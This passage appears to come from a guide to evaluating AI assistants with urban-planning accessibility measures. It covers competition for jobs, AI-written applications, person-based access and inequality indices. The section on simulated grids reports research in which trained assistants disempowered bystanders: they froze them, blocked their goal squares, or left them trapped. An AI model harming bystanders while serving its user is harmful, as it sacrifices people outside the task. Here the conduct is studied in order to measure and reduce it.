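| 2 | 100,000 | 150 | 0.167 | 132 | 167 | 16.7 |
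| 3 | 60,000 | 180 | 0.237 | 186 | 190 | 31.6 |
| Total | 200,000 | 490 | 0.623 | 490 | 490 | 24.5 |

The unconstrained scores are in doctors per cubic minute, which is hard to interpret. The total-constrained scores have a clear unit but ignore population. The singly-constrained scores account for population, so zone 2 receives more doctors. The last column divides these scores by population, and zone 2 still has only half as many doctors per resident as zone 1.

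With a weight of 1/t^0.1, travel time hardly matters, and all three zones have between 24 and 25 doctors per 10,000 residents. The regional average is 24.5 at any rate of decay, because the method always divides up the same 490 doctors. It can therefore show who gains and loses from a new road, but never an average gain. This is a serious limitation for an evaluator, because an assistant could fill vacancies that would otherwise stay empty, or match people to jobs that suit them better, without changing the adjusted average.

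Miller describes a further refinement, in which a worker with many alternatives adds less to the competition for any one job. The competition for each workplace depends on workers' accessibility, which itself depends on the competition, so the planner recalculates both until the values stop changing. This happens only if there are as many workers as jobs, so the method can't be used for the two towns with 400 workers and 200 jobs. The doubly-constrained measure has the same requirement. It suits cases such as pupils and school places, where each pupil needs exactly one place.

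### When to leave competition out

Competition should not reduce the score when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, as in Soukhov and colleagues' example of a national park with plenty of space. Information is usually non-rival too. If an assistant explains a benefits letter to one claimant, the next claimant can understand hers just as well. Dividing the score for such a goal by the number of people who want it would give a useful assistant a lower score as more people wanted its help.

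Many opportunities become rival only when demand is high. City parks, for example, can fill up, and *Reuniting Accessibility Measures with Spatial Interaction Principles* (Soukhov, 2025) applies the competition-adjusted measures to parkland in Toronto. When the law guarantees a benefit to everyone who qualifies, claimants compete for the time of the officials who process claims rather than for the benefit itself. If AI assistants help twice as many people appeal, everyone may wait longer. The evaluator can account for this by adding delay instead of dividing the benefit among claimants.

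Information can also lose its value as it spreads. A tip about an unadvertised flat is useful to the first person who hears it and nearly worthless to the hundredth, because only one household can rent the flat. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the outcome is rival, even when the information that leads to it is not.

### Users and non-users in the same market

AI assistants rarely reach everyone at once, so people who have one may compete with people who don't, much as drivers and bus passengers compete for the same jobs. *Multimodal spatial availability* (Soukhov, Tarriño-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) extends the singly-constrained measure to several modes of transport. An evaluator can treat applying for a job with an assistant and applying without one as two modes.

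Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 100 jobs. The effort of applying gives each job a weight of 0.4 without the assistant and 0.8 with it. The table compares Hansen's measure with the number of jobs each group receives when they are divided in proportion to these weights.

| Who has the assistant | Hansen's measure, group 1 | Hansen's measure, group 2 | Jobs, group 1 | Jobs, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
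| Nobody | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Group 1 only | 80 | 40 | 67 | 33 |
| Everyone | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

A trial that gave the assistant only to group 1 would find that users were twice as likely as non-users to get a job. That finding would be true, but half of the 34-job gap would come from jobs that group 2 lost. Giving the assistant to everyone would create no extra jobs, although Hansen's measure would double for both groups.

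Heitzig and Potham's measure can also miss this competition. If each of ten people could be certain of getting the last flat as long as the other nine did not apply, their separate capability scores could all count it as attainable. The scores reflect competition only if the evaluator models other people's applications.

### Bystanders in a simulated grid

An assistant can also harm people who are not competing for the same thing, by getting in their way. Yang and colleagues call anyone who shares an environment with the assistant but is not its user a bystander. They measure the bystander's effective empowerment along a simulated run. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, then take the difference:

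bystander disempowerment = empowerment with the reference assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

A positive result means that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. The bystander has lost influence if their moves lead to different squares with the reference assistant but to the same square with the trained one. This can happen even if no place becomes unreachable, as when a robot carries someone from room to room on its own schedule.

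Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 400 randomly generated layouts of a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. In each layout, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each head for a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. The assistants had one of four sets of abilities, and each set was tested on 100 layouts. For each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, but according to an appendix, this assistant knows the user's goal, so wrong guesses probably do not explain its effects on bystanders.

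| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses empowerment: user-empowerment objective | Bystander loses empowerment: goal-inference objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was too small to be statistically reliable for the assistants that moved around the grid, but it was large for the more powerful ones. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the goal-inference version did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The user's empowerment was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so the empowerment version had less reason to prevent movement.

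Assistants also harmed the bystander in other ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. Another rearranged boxes to create a narrow passage and stayed in it. In a layout where a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, an assistant could have moved the box but didn't, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

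Whether this last case counts as harm depends on the baseline. The reference assistant acted at random, so it would sometimes move the box by accident. The trained assistant left the bystander worse off than the random one would have, but no worse off than with no assistant. A random assistant with the power to freeze people would also sometimes freeze the bystander, which may make the trained assistants in the last row look better. An evaluator should normally compare an assistant with the situation people would face without it.

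The rates measure how often bystanders lost any empowerment in these layouts. They don't measure how much bystanders lost or how often this would happen in an office or a home. The layout generator was designed to place the user where boxes could trap them. The simulated bystanders followed fixed rules, so they could not complain, negotiate or learn to avoid the assistant, and the grid had no equivalent of the laws and customs that protect bystanders in ordinary life. The experiment does show that an assistant can harm bystanders unintentionally, and that the harm can depend heavily on the assistant's objective.

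### The cost of protecting bystanders

One remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's.

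The joint objective gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. Equal weights would often be wrong. A landlord who has to return a deposit loses money and some influence over the tenant, but few people would want the tenant's assistant to protect the landlord from that loss. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes impractical in a crowd.

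### AI-written job applications

Job markets provide evidence about real rivals. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. It compares jobs posted from January 2021 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with jobs posted from then until July 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
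| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |

The number of applications per job more than doubled, while the share of jobs that led to a hire barely changed. The average application was therefore less than half as likely to succeed as before, which fits the two-town example. But AI was not the only possible cause. The later sample had 46 per cent more workers and 17 per cent fewer jobs, while applications per worker rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. AI may have attracted some of the additional workers, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how many.

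Language models also made job applications less informative by making them easier to write. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each application addressed the job description. Before ChatGPT, a rating one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Workers who spent more time on an application tended to get higher ratings, and the ratings predicted whether they would complete the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers placed much less value on tailored applications, and the ratings no longer predicted completion.

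To estimate who gains and loses from this change, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Workers as a group were 4 per cent worse off, even counting the effort they saved on writing, while employers gained less than 1 per cent. The simulation leaves out any benefit from AI making workers more productive.

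Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, provide evidence that is closer to experimental. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on certain paid plans a button that wrote their cover letters. The researchers compared changes for workers with and without access, using data on 5.8 million applications over eight months. Employers could not see who had used the tool.

Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored to the job and raised the chance that an employer would contact the worker by 5.2 per cent, although the second estimate was not robust. But Cui and colleagues found no change across the market in wages or in the number of interviews, hires or completed jobs. The tool may have helped some people get ahead of others, but there is no sign that it created more opportunities during the months studied.

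The tool also appears to have affected people who did not use it. After its launch, the link between a tailored letter and being contacted weakened by 52 per cent, and it weakened for letters written both with and without the tool. A worker who tailored a letter by hand could no longer expect the same advantage. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site instead, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the launch. The study also did not directly measure how many jobs non-users lost.

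Cui and colleagues found no fall in wages, whereas Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicted one. The results are compatible because the simulation removed all the information in applications, while the real tool removed only part of it, and Cui and colleagues' study covered only the first few months.

Employers can use AI too. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton (2025) of a tool that writes job posts on a similar website. The tool led to more posts but no more matches between employers and workers. Counting only advertised jobs would have shown a gain for applicants, so an evaluation of such a tool should count jobs filled as well.

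Writing help does not have to make applications less useful. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wiles, Munyikwa and others, in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar improved workers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied. Corrections can make a worker's real skills easier to see, whereas generated text can hide the differences between workers. But a benefit to the workers who receive help does not show what would happen if every applicant had it.

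### A procedure for testing rivals and bystanders

1. Mark each goal on the list as rival, non-rival or rival only above a certain level of demand. A useful test is to ask whether each person's chances would fall, or their wait would grow, if twice as many people pursued the goal.
2. For each rival goal, record how many places are available and how many people are seeking them. Report the competition-adjusted score beside the ordinary one.
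3. List the people whom the assistant affects without serving them, such as other applicants, colleagues who share a calendar and staff who read applications. Decide before the trial what to measure for each group.
4. Choose several markets with little overlap, such as towns far apart or separate categories of work. Randomly decide whether to offer the assistant to nobody, some people or everyone in each market. Where only some people get it, choose them at random as well.
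5. Compare users with non-users in the same market, then compare those non-users with people in markets without the assistant. In the example with 100 jobs, users get 67 jobs and non-users 33, but non-users would have had 50 if nobody had the assistant.
6. Compare markets where everyone has the assistant with markets where nobody does. Count the places filled and check how well the matches last, because the adjusted score cannot detect either kind of improvement.
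7. If a trial across whole markets is impossible, simulate several levels of adoption and label the results as simulations. Describe any measured gain for users as the gain at the level of adoption in the trial.

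## Finding who gains and who is left out

A trial may find that an assistant helps more tenants recover their deposits without showing which tenants it helped. The average would be the same whether the extra successes all went to people who read well and had a free afternoon or to people who were struggling. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs scores for individual people, which urban planners rarely have because they usually score places.

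### Different days at the same address

Most accessibility measures give the same score to everyone who lives in the same block. *Accessibility measures* calls these place-based. Person-based measures also account for personal commitments and traits such as age and disability, but they need travel diaries or detailed surveys, so planners use them less often.

Many person-based measures build on time geography, which the Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand set out in 1970. He pointed out that people have to be in certain places at certain times and can use only the opportunities that fit into the gaps. They may be limited by physical constraints such as how fast they can walk, by having to meet someone else, or by rules such as an office's opening hours. Everything a person could reach between two fixed commitments makes up a "space-time prism".

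*Evaluating Gender Differences in Individual Accessibility* (Kwan, 2000) describes a mother who has to stay at work until 5 p.m., buy groceries, and collect her daughter from childcare by 6. Suppose the childcare centre is 25 minutes from her workplace and the shopping takes 20 minutes. She has 15 minutes left for a detour, so she can use a shop that adds 10 minutes to the trip but not one that adds 20. A colleague who lives next door to her and has no child to collect could use either shop, yet a place-based measure gives them the same score. Keeping the centre open until 6.30 would give the mother 45 minutes for a detour instead of 15, without any new roads or shops.

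Kwan scores a whole day by listing a person's fixed activities and working out the area the person could cover in each gap, including the gaps after leaving home and before returning. Two fixed activities, such as work and a church event, leave three gaps. One version of the score is the number of opportunities in the combined area.

In 1998, Kwan compared place-based measures of accessibility with measures built on people's own schedules. The schedule-based measures showed gender differences that the place-based ones missed. Place-based scores also described men better than women, since men's individual accessibility more closely followed the pattern of accessibility across the city. This is probably because childcare and housework tie many women to particular places and times, so what is near home matters less than what they have time to visit.

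Person-based measures can fail when the data are incomplete, as Kwan's 2000 study shows. She had GPS records for 89 drivers around Lexington, Kentucky, but did not know which of their activities were fixed, so she counted the businesses within a quarter of a mile of their routes. Women with children under 16 averaged 2,774 businesses, compared with 2,273 for other women and about 2,370 for men. The difference between the two groups of women was not statistically significant, and Kwan warns that it does not mean mothers had better access. The count is closer to a measure of mobility than of access, because a parent who spends every afternoon driving children around town passes many shops without having time to stop.

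An AI assistant can give people more usable time because it is available at midnight, when advice offices are closed. But if the last step is a call to a housing department that closes at five, a tenant who works until five still can't finish the task. Test conditions matter too. Few carers ever have two quiet hours, so a two-hour session in a quiet room doesn't show what they can do on a normal day. An evaluator should ask participants when they are free, how long they usually have before an interruption and which device they would use, then test whether the task fits those conditions.

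### Cars, fares and safety

Place-based scores often assume a way of travelling as well. Suppose residents of a suburb can reach 100,000 jobs in 45 minutes by car and 20,000 by bus, and 80 per cent of them can use a car. The average is 84,000 jobs, which is wrong for both groups. A planner should report the two groups separately and not assume that both adults in a one-car household can drive to work.

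A job 30 minutes away by train is out of reach for a resident who can't afford the train, so the planner can set a daily fare limit as well as a time limit and count only the jobs within both. For a wheelchair user, the planner has to remove stations without lifts before calculating travel times. For a worker who would not walk through an unlit underpass after a late shift, the planner should leave the underpass out of night-time routes. Timetables don't include any of this, so planners have to ask residents which routes they can use.

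Comparing travel times will not show who can reach fewer opportunities. *When Proximity Falls Short* (Marin-Flores, Ferres and Tenkanen, 2025) uses a month of mobile phone records to locate homes and workplaces in Santiago, Chile, and estimates the commute between them by public transport or on foot. Average commuting times did not differ significantly between socioeconomic groups, but residents of low-income areas could reach far fewer opportunities than those in high-income areas. Some poorer workers may settle for whatever job is close enough. The paper cites research from Mexico City in which lower-income workers limited their travel to save money, sometimes by taking informal work near home.

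Two weaknesses in the Santiago estimates could distort the comparison of commuting times. They assume that everyone walks or takes public transport, even people who drive, and they use the fastest one per cent of simulated trips, which leaves out much of the waiting. The gap in access, however, fits the usual pattern in unequal cities.

### From resources to capabilities

Sen's example of two people with identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled, shows that the same resource can give people different freedoms. Economists who follow him use the term "conversion factor" for a trait or circumstance that affects how much a person can do with a resource. For an AI assistant, conversion factors include literacy, eyesight, a private place to type and money for a subscription.

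Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built an evaluation framework on this idea for tools that answer questions about sexual and reproductive health. Following Sen, it separates resources (a chatbot), conversion factors (stigma and health literacy), capabilities (the freedom to make an informed decision about contraception) and "functionings" (what the person actually achieves). Designers work backwards from the achievements people want to the features a tool needs, while evaluators work forwards, asking at each stage what could stop a person from reaching the next.

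The researchers took 369 common questions from a contraception website and linked them to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of basic human capabilities. Twelve people aged 18 to 62 then tried a specialised chatbot, ChatGPT and Google Search. The same features widened some participants' capabilities and narrowed others', depending on their profession, gender identity and experience with AI. Zhong and colleagues explain that a short answer may help one user to act but discourage another from checking the source, and that a chatbot with a female persona may lead men to think the service isn't for them.

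With twelve participants, the study can show that users differ, but not how often or which groups generally do better. Its general-purpose model, GPT-4o mini, is also far behind current ones. The framework is more useful for planning a larger trial, in which the evaluator lists the likely conversion factors beforehand and records them for every participant.

Conversion factors can change a score a lot. Suppose an assistant explains an appeal form in English, and a fluent reader then has a goal-attainment capability of 0.9 for the appeal, while a claimant with little English has 0.3. In Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, with ζ = 2, the appeal adds 0.81 to the fluent reader's sum and 0.09 to the other claimant's, a ninefold difference.

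### Unequal gains from the same assistant

An early field experiment in Kenya found that an AI assistant could help some people and harm others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners and randomly gave some of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The others received printed-style business guides, which hardly anyone mentioned using.

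The average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero and not statistically significant. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial did about 15 per cent better with the assistant, while those below the median did about 8 per cent worse. In the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the loss for the lower group is nearly 10 per cent, and the gain for the upper group is still over 15 per cent but less certain.

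The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different suggestions from the nearly two dozen that the average owner received. Weaker performers were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, changes that lose money if they don't suit the business. Stronger performers found more specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in performance. If it is right, the important conversion factor was judgement, and an evaluator who rated only the quality of the advice would have missed it.

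*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. In late 2025, the researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had access to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, where zero is the average for less educated participants without the assistant.

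| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With the assistant | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |

With the assistant, both less and more educated participants improved, and the gap between them shrank by three-quarters. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same problem. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had kept a little of what they gained, but they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated users. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked at the task themselves. People chose how hard to work, so this comparison may partly reflect differences in ability or motivation.

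Other evidence is mixed on whether AI helps novices or experienced workers more. Cruces and colleagues review a 2025 study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The gain was 30 to 34 per cent for novices and less skilled agents, and small for the most experienced. But a 2026 analysis of more than 160,000 software developers found gains mainly among experienced ones.

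*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in Taiwan of a system that chose a sequence of problems for each student on a Python course. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008. Only the beginners' gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two groups differ. If they are treated as independent samples, the published p-values imply that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 13 per cent of the time. The trial is decent evidence that the system helps beginners and weaker evidence that it narrows the gap between the two groups.

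The results may be mixed because the two tasks left different amounts to the user. The Argentine task supplied all the information needed, so the assistant could handle most of the difficult parts. In Kenya, owners had to judge which advice suited their own business, and a bad choice cost them money. If so, assistants narrow gaps when they can complete the task and widen them when users have to choose among their suggestions. The two trials also differed in length, in the model they used and in how they defined the weaker group, so this explanation needs testing. An evaluator could test it by giving the same participants one task of each kind.

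### People who never use the assistant

The Kenyan trial recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and its median participant had a college degree. The Argentine trial recruited from survey panels and required participants to have a personal computer. Neither trial can show what an assistant does for people who are rarely online, and most working-age adults worldwide still do not use generative AI.

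Microsoft regularly publishes estimates of AI use by country, based on anonymised records of activity on its products and adjusted for access to devices and use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimates are therefore least certain where few people have the kinds of device that Microsoft can observe.

Microsoft estimated that 18.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide, and 33.0 per cent in the United States, used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese press report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table compares the regional figures in that press report with Microsoft's (2026) first-quarter figures.

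| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Ratio | 1.79 | 1.78 |

IT之家 reported that the gap had widened further, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio hardly changed, because use in the South grew at least as fast relative to its starting level. Evaluators should report both the difference and the ratio, since the same figures can look like a growing gap or a stable one depending on which is given.

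Language may also limit who gains from AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for national income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that language is the cause, but it is a good reason to test an assistant in the languages its users speak at home. National averages also cannot show whether poor households within a rich country are left out.

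Differences in how many people use an assistant can outweigh differences in how much each user benefits. If an assistant let every user achieve two more goals and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain per working-age person would be 0.58 goals in the North and 0.32 in the South. These averages may overstate the gains, because non-users may lose out when they compete with users.

### Adding up ten tenants

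Once every person has a score, the evaluator must decide how to combine the scores. Suppose the evaluator scores ten tenants by how many equally important goals each can attain. The table lists the tenants from poorest to richest and shows their scores with no assistant, with assistant A, with assistant B, and after the local advice office closes and no assistant replaces it.

| Case | Goals each tenant can attain | Average | Gini | Palma ratio | Below 5 goals |
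|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8, 10 | 6 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Assistant A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 10, 12, 12, 14 | 8 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Assistant B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Office closes | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Assistant A has the highest average gain, although the four poorest tenants gain nothing from using it. Ranking by the average is utilitarian because it counts a gain equally no matter who receives it.

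The Gini coefficient reflects concern about inequality itself. It is the average difference between two people's scores across all pairs (including each person paired with themselves), divided by twice the mean. It equals 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. Closing the office gives a perfect Gini of 0 even though every tenant loses out, because they all end up equally badly off. Philosophers call this levelling down. An evaluator should always report the average and the lowest scores alongside the Gini.

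The Gini is a poor choice for scores in bits because, like any ratio, it changes with how finely the evaluator divides the goals. Splitting every goal in two would add one bit to each person's score, which would lower the Gini of two people with 2 and 4 bits from 0.17 to 0.13.

Marin-Flores and colleagues describe the Palma ratio in accessibility studies as the average accessibility of the richest 10 per cent divided by that of the poorest 40 per cent. It is easy to explain but leaves out the middle half of the population. With no assistant, the ratio would stay at 2.5 even if the five tenants in the middle lost every goal they had.

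To calculate the concentration index, an analyst uses everyone's scores, as with the Gini, but ranks people by income instead of by score. In the table, scores never fall as income rises, so the two indices would be equal. If the scores with no assistant ran in the opposite order, with the poorest tenant able to attain ten goals, the Gini would still be 0.18 but the concentration index would be −0.18. The concentration index can be zero even when access is unequal. For example, disabled tenants could be far behind others at every income level without affecting it.

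### How much is enough

A sufficiency threshold identifies who has too little instead of comparing who has more. In *Transport Justice* (2016), Karel Martens argues that a transport system is fair if it gives everyone sufficient accessibility. On this view, inequality among people who already have enough is not the planner's main concern. In a 2017 review of theories of justice in transport, Pereira, Schwanen and Banister also support minimum standards of access to key destinations. They add that policies should respect individual rights, prioritize disadvantaged groups and reduce inequality of opportunity.

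The choice of minimum can decide which assistant is better. With a minimum of five goals, assistant B is better because it leaves no tenant below the minimum. With a minimum of seven, A and B tie, since each leaves four tenants below it. With a minimum of eight, A is better, since it leaves four tenants below and B leaves seven.

Counting the people below the minimum also leaves out how far below it they are. When the minimum is seven goals, the four poorest tenants fall three short with A but only one short with B. An evaluator can report the average shortfall along with the count. It is better still to define the minimum as specific goals, such as understanding an eviction notice and replying before the deadline, because a tenant may reach seven easy goals without reaching either of these.

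### Heitzig and Potham's population score

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, I, into a single score for a population:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much priority the least powerful people get. When ξ = 1, a person who can attain N goals for certain and at once adds 2^(−I) = 1/N to the sum. The formula then takes the logarithm of the sum and reverses the sign. Going from one goal to two lowers a person's fraction by 1/2 (from 1 to 1/2), while going from 32 to 64 lowers it by only 1/64 (from 1/32 to 1/64).

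| Power of two people, in bits | Goals | Average power | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 6 | 2 and 64 | 3.5 | 0.96 |

The second pair has the same average power as the first but scores lower because the two people have unequal power. The third pair has a much higher average, and 66 goals in total compared with the first pair's 8, but still scores slightly below the first. A pair in which one person has 1 bit can never quite reach a score of 1.00, however powerful the other person becomes.

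Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they do for individual power. One axiom requires the score to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their positions. Another requires it to stay the same when an infinitely powerful person joins the population. They also require the score to rise whenever anyone gains power and nobody loses any, so P falls if some people lose power and nobody gains any. For the ten tenants, P is −0.54 with assistant B, −0.67 with A, −0.89 with no assistant and −1.74 after the office closes.

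These scores are negative because P falls as the population grows. P is 1 for two people with 2 bits each and 0 for four people with 2 bits each, although nobody in the larger group is worse off. An evaluator comparing groups of different sizes should divide the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm.

### Is such strong protection justified?

Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to other people cannot make up for some losses. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0, or from two goals they can be sure of reaching to one. No gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for that loss, provided that k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person when ξ = 1, seven when ξ = 3, and 1,023 when ξ = 10.

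The paper acknowledges that this level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights. There is a good case for such protection when a person's last remaining choice is whether to accept or refuse medical treatment. Most people would not let a hospital take that choice away from one patient to give others more options.

A critic can reply that the formula protects a person's last choice even when it is trivial. The measure of individual power treats all goals as equal, so the lost bit could be the choice between two fonts. It would be absurd to protect that choice no matter how much seven other people would lose. The formula is easier to defend if the evaluator applies it only to a short list of essential goals and uses a milder rule for the rest.

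How strongly to prefer equality is also a value judgement, which the axioms do not determine. With ξ = 0.5, the pair with 1 and 6 bits scores 0.27 and the pair with 2 bits each scores 0, which reverses the ranking in the table. The two pairs tie when ξ is about 0.95. Reporting this break-even value shows readers that ξ = 1 only just favours the equal pair.

P also does not depend on who the losers are. It would stay the same if the scores of disabled and non-disabled people were swapped, or those of rich and poor people. Evaluators have to report the results for each group separately, whatever formula they use.

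### What every report should include

The evaluator should choose the groups before the trial, using the conversion factors that seem most likely to matter, and recruit enough people in each. If about half of a group succeeds, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points with 25 people and 10 points with 100. Some combinations of factors should have their own group, such as people with poor eyesight who have only a phone. The results should include people who dropped out or never managed to log in, because they are the ones the assistant failed most completely.

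Luck affects test scores, which makes it harder to measure whether an assistant helps the worst-off tenth. If an evaluator picks out the people with the lowest scores on a first test, some of them will improve on a second test because they were unlucky the first time. The evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen group and comparing its lowest-scoring tenth with the lowest-scoring tenth of a group without it. But the two tenths may contain different kinds of people, so the comparison does not show that the assistant helped any particular person.

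Estimating the share made worse off is harder, because nobody can observe the same attempt with and without the assistant. Suppose 50 per cent of people succeed without it and 60 per cent succeed with it. The assistant may have helped 10 per cent and harmed nobody, or helped 50 per cent and harmed 40 per cent. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) makes a similar point about averages and develops statistical tests for how effects vary among individuals. An evaluator can also have each participant attempt several similar goals with the assistant and several without, in random order. Repeated attempts help separate a real loss from bad luck, although what people learn in one attempt may affect the next.

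The table below is a minimum report for the ten tenants, whose scores are known exactly. Only the richest tenant does worse with assistant B, because they can attain nine goals instead of ten.

| Result to report | Assistant A | Assistant B | What to add in a real trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, four poorest tenants | 0 goals | 2 goals | Number of people and margin of error |
| Average gain, other six tenants | 3.3 goals | 0.3 goals | The same, for every group chosen in advance |
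| Worst-off tenth, without and with the assistant | 4 and 4 goals | 4 and 6 goals | Which essential goals they still cannot attain |
| Share made worse off | 0% | 10% | The possible range, who they are and how much they lose |

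## Checking the score against people's lives

A tenant's score counts the goals she could attain. It is a proxy for whether her life goes better, which is harder to measure. An assistant could raise her score from four goals to six without helping her recover any more money or worry any less about eviction. An evaluator therefore needs to choose an outcome that is not used in the score, such as deposits returned or jobs held, and test whether people with higher scores do better on it.

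Hansen compared his accessibility scores only with residential growth. Later researchers have compared access with employment, diet and daily travel, and the strength of the link varies widely by outcome.

### Access and employment

*Does transport help people to gain employment?* (Bastiaanssen, Johnson and Lucas, 2020) reviewed 93 studies of transport and work. Most found that people with better transport were more likely to have a job. The researchers could combine the figures from only the 20 studies that used the same kind of statistical model.

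Twelve of the 20 studies compared people with and without a car. Overall, the odds of having a job were 1.79 times as high for people with a car. Odds are the number of people who have a job divided by the number who don't. If 50 in every 100 people without a car have a job, about 64 in every 100 people with a car would. The other eight studies used the average commuting time in a person's neighbourhood. Each extra minute multiplied the odds by 0.986, so if 50 in 100 people in one neighbourhood have a job, about 46 in 100 would where the average commute is ten minutes longer.

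Neither figure tests an accessibility score. A car is a resource, like the bicycles in Sen's example. Average commuting times cover only people who have jobs, so they leave out people who can't work because of bad transport. The review found 33 studies that used job accessibility itself, usually a count of jobs within 30 or 45 minutes or a gravity measure, but their measures differed too much to combine and their results were mixed. Of ten US studies that followed welfare recipients over time, three found that better access helped people find or keep work, four found no significant effect and three found a negative association.

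Sixty years after Hansen's article, the best pooled evidence was about cars and commuting times, not the scores that planners calculate. AI evaluators could avoid the same problem by publishing the raw results for each goal, so that other researchers can recalculate everyone's scores with the same method.

The pooled figures also don't establish cause and effect, because having a job can help someone buy a car. Only three of the 12 car studies tried to correct for this. Experiments provide better evidence, and Bastiaanssen and colleagues describe several. In Washington and Addis Ababa, researchers gave public transport subsidies to randomly chosen jobseekers, who became more likely to find work, at least in the short run. In France, vouchers for driving lessons slightly improved young people's long-term job prospects, but a mismatch between their skills and the available jobs mattered more.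 These experiments suggest that easier travel helps some people find work, but they don't show that an accessibility score can predict who will benefit.

### Sorting

People choose where to live, and the reasons for their choice often also affect the outcome being measured. Economists call this sorting. Suppose access has no effect on employment, and 90 per cent of skilled workers and 50 per cent of unskilled workers have jobs wherever they live. Skilled workers make up 80 per cent of residents in an expensive district beside the station, but only 20 per cent in a remote one. Employment is then 82 per cent beside the station and 58 per cent in the remote district. A planner who compared the two would wrongly attribute the 24-point difference to the station.

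Sorting can also hide a real benefit. If a city builds its social housing near railway stations, the people with the best access may be those who, for other reasons, struggle most to find work. Likewise, commuting times tend to rise with income, so a prosperous suburb can have both long commutes and high employment.
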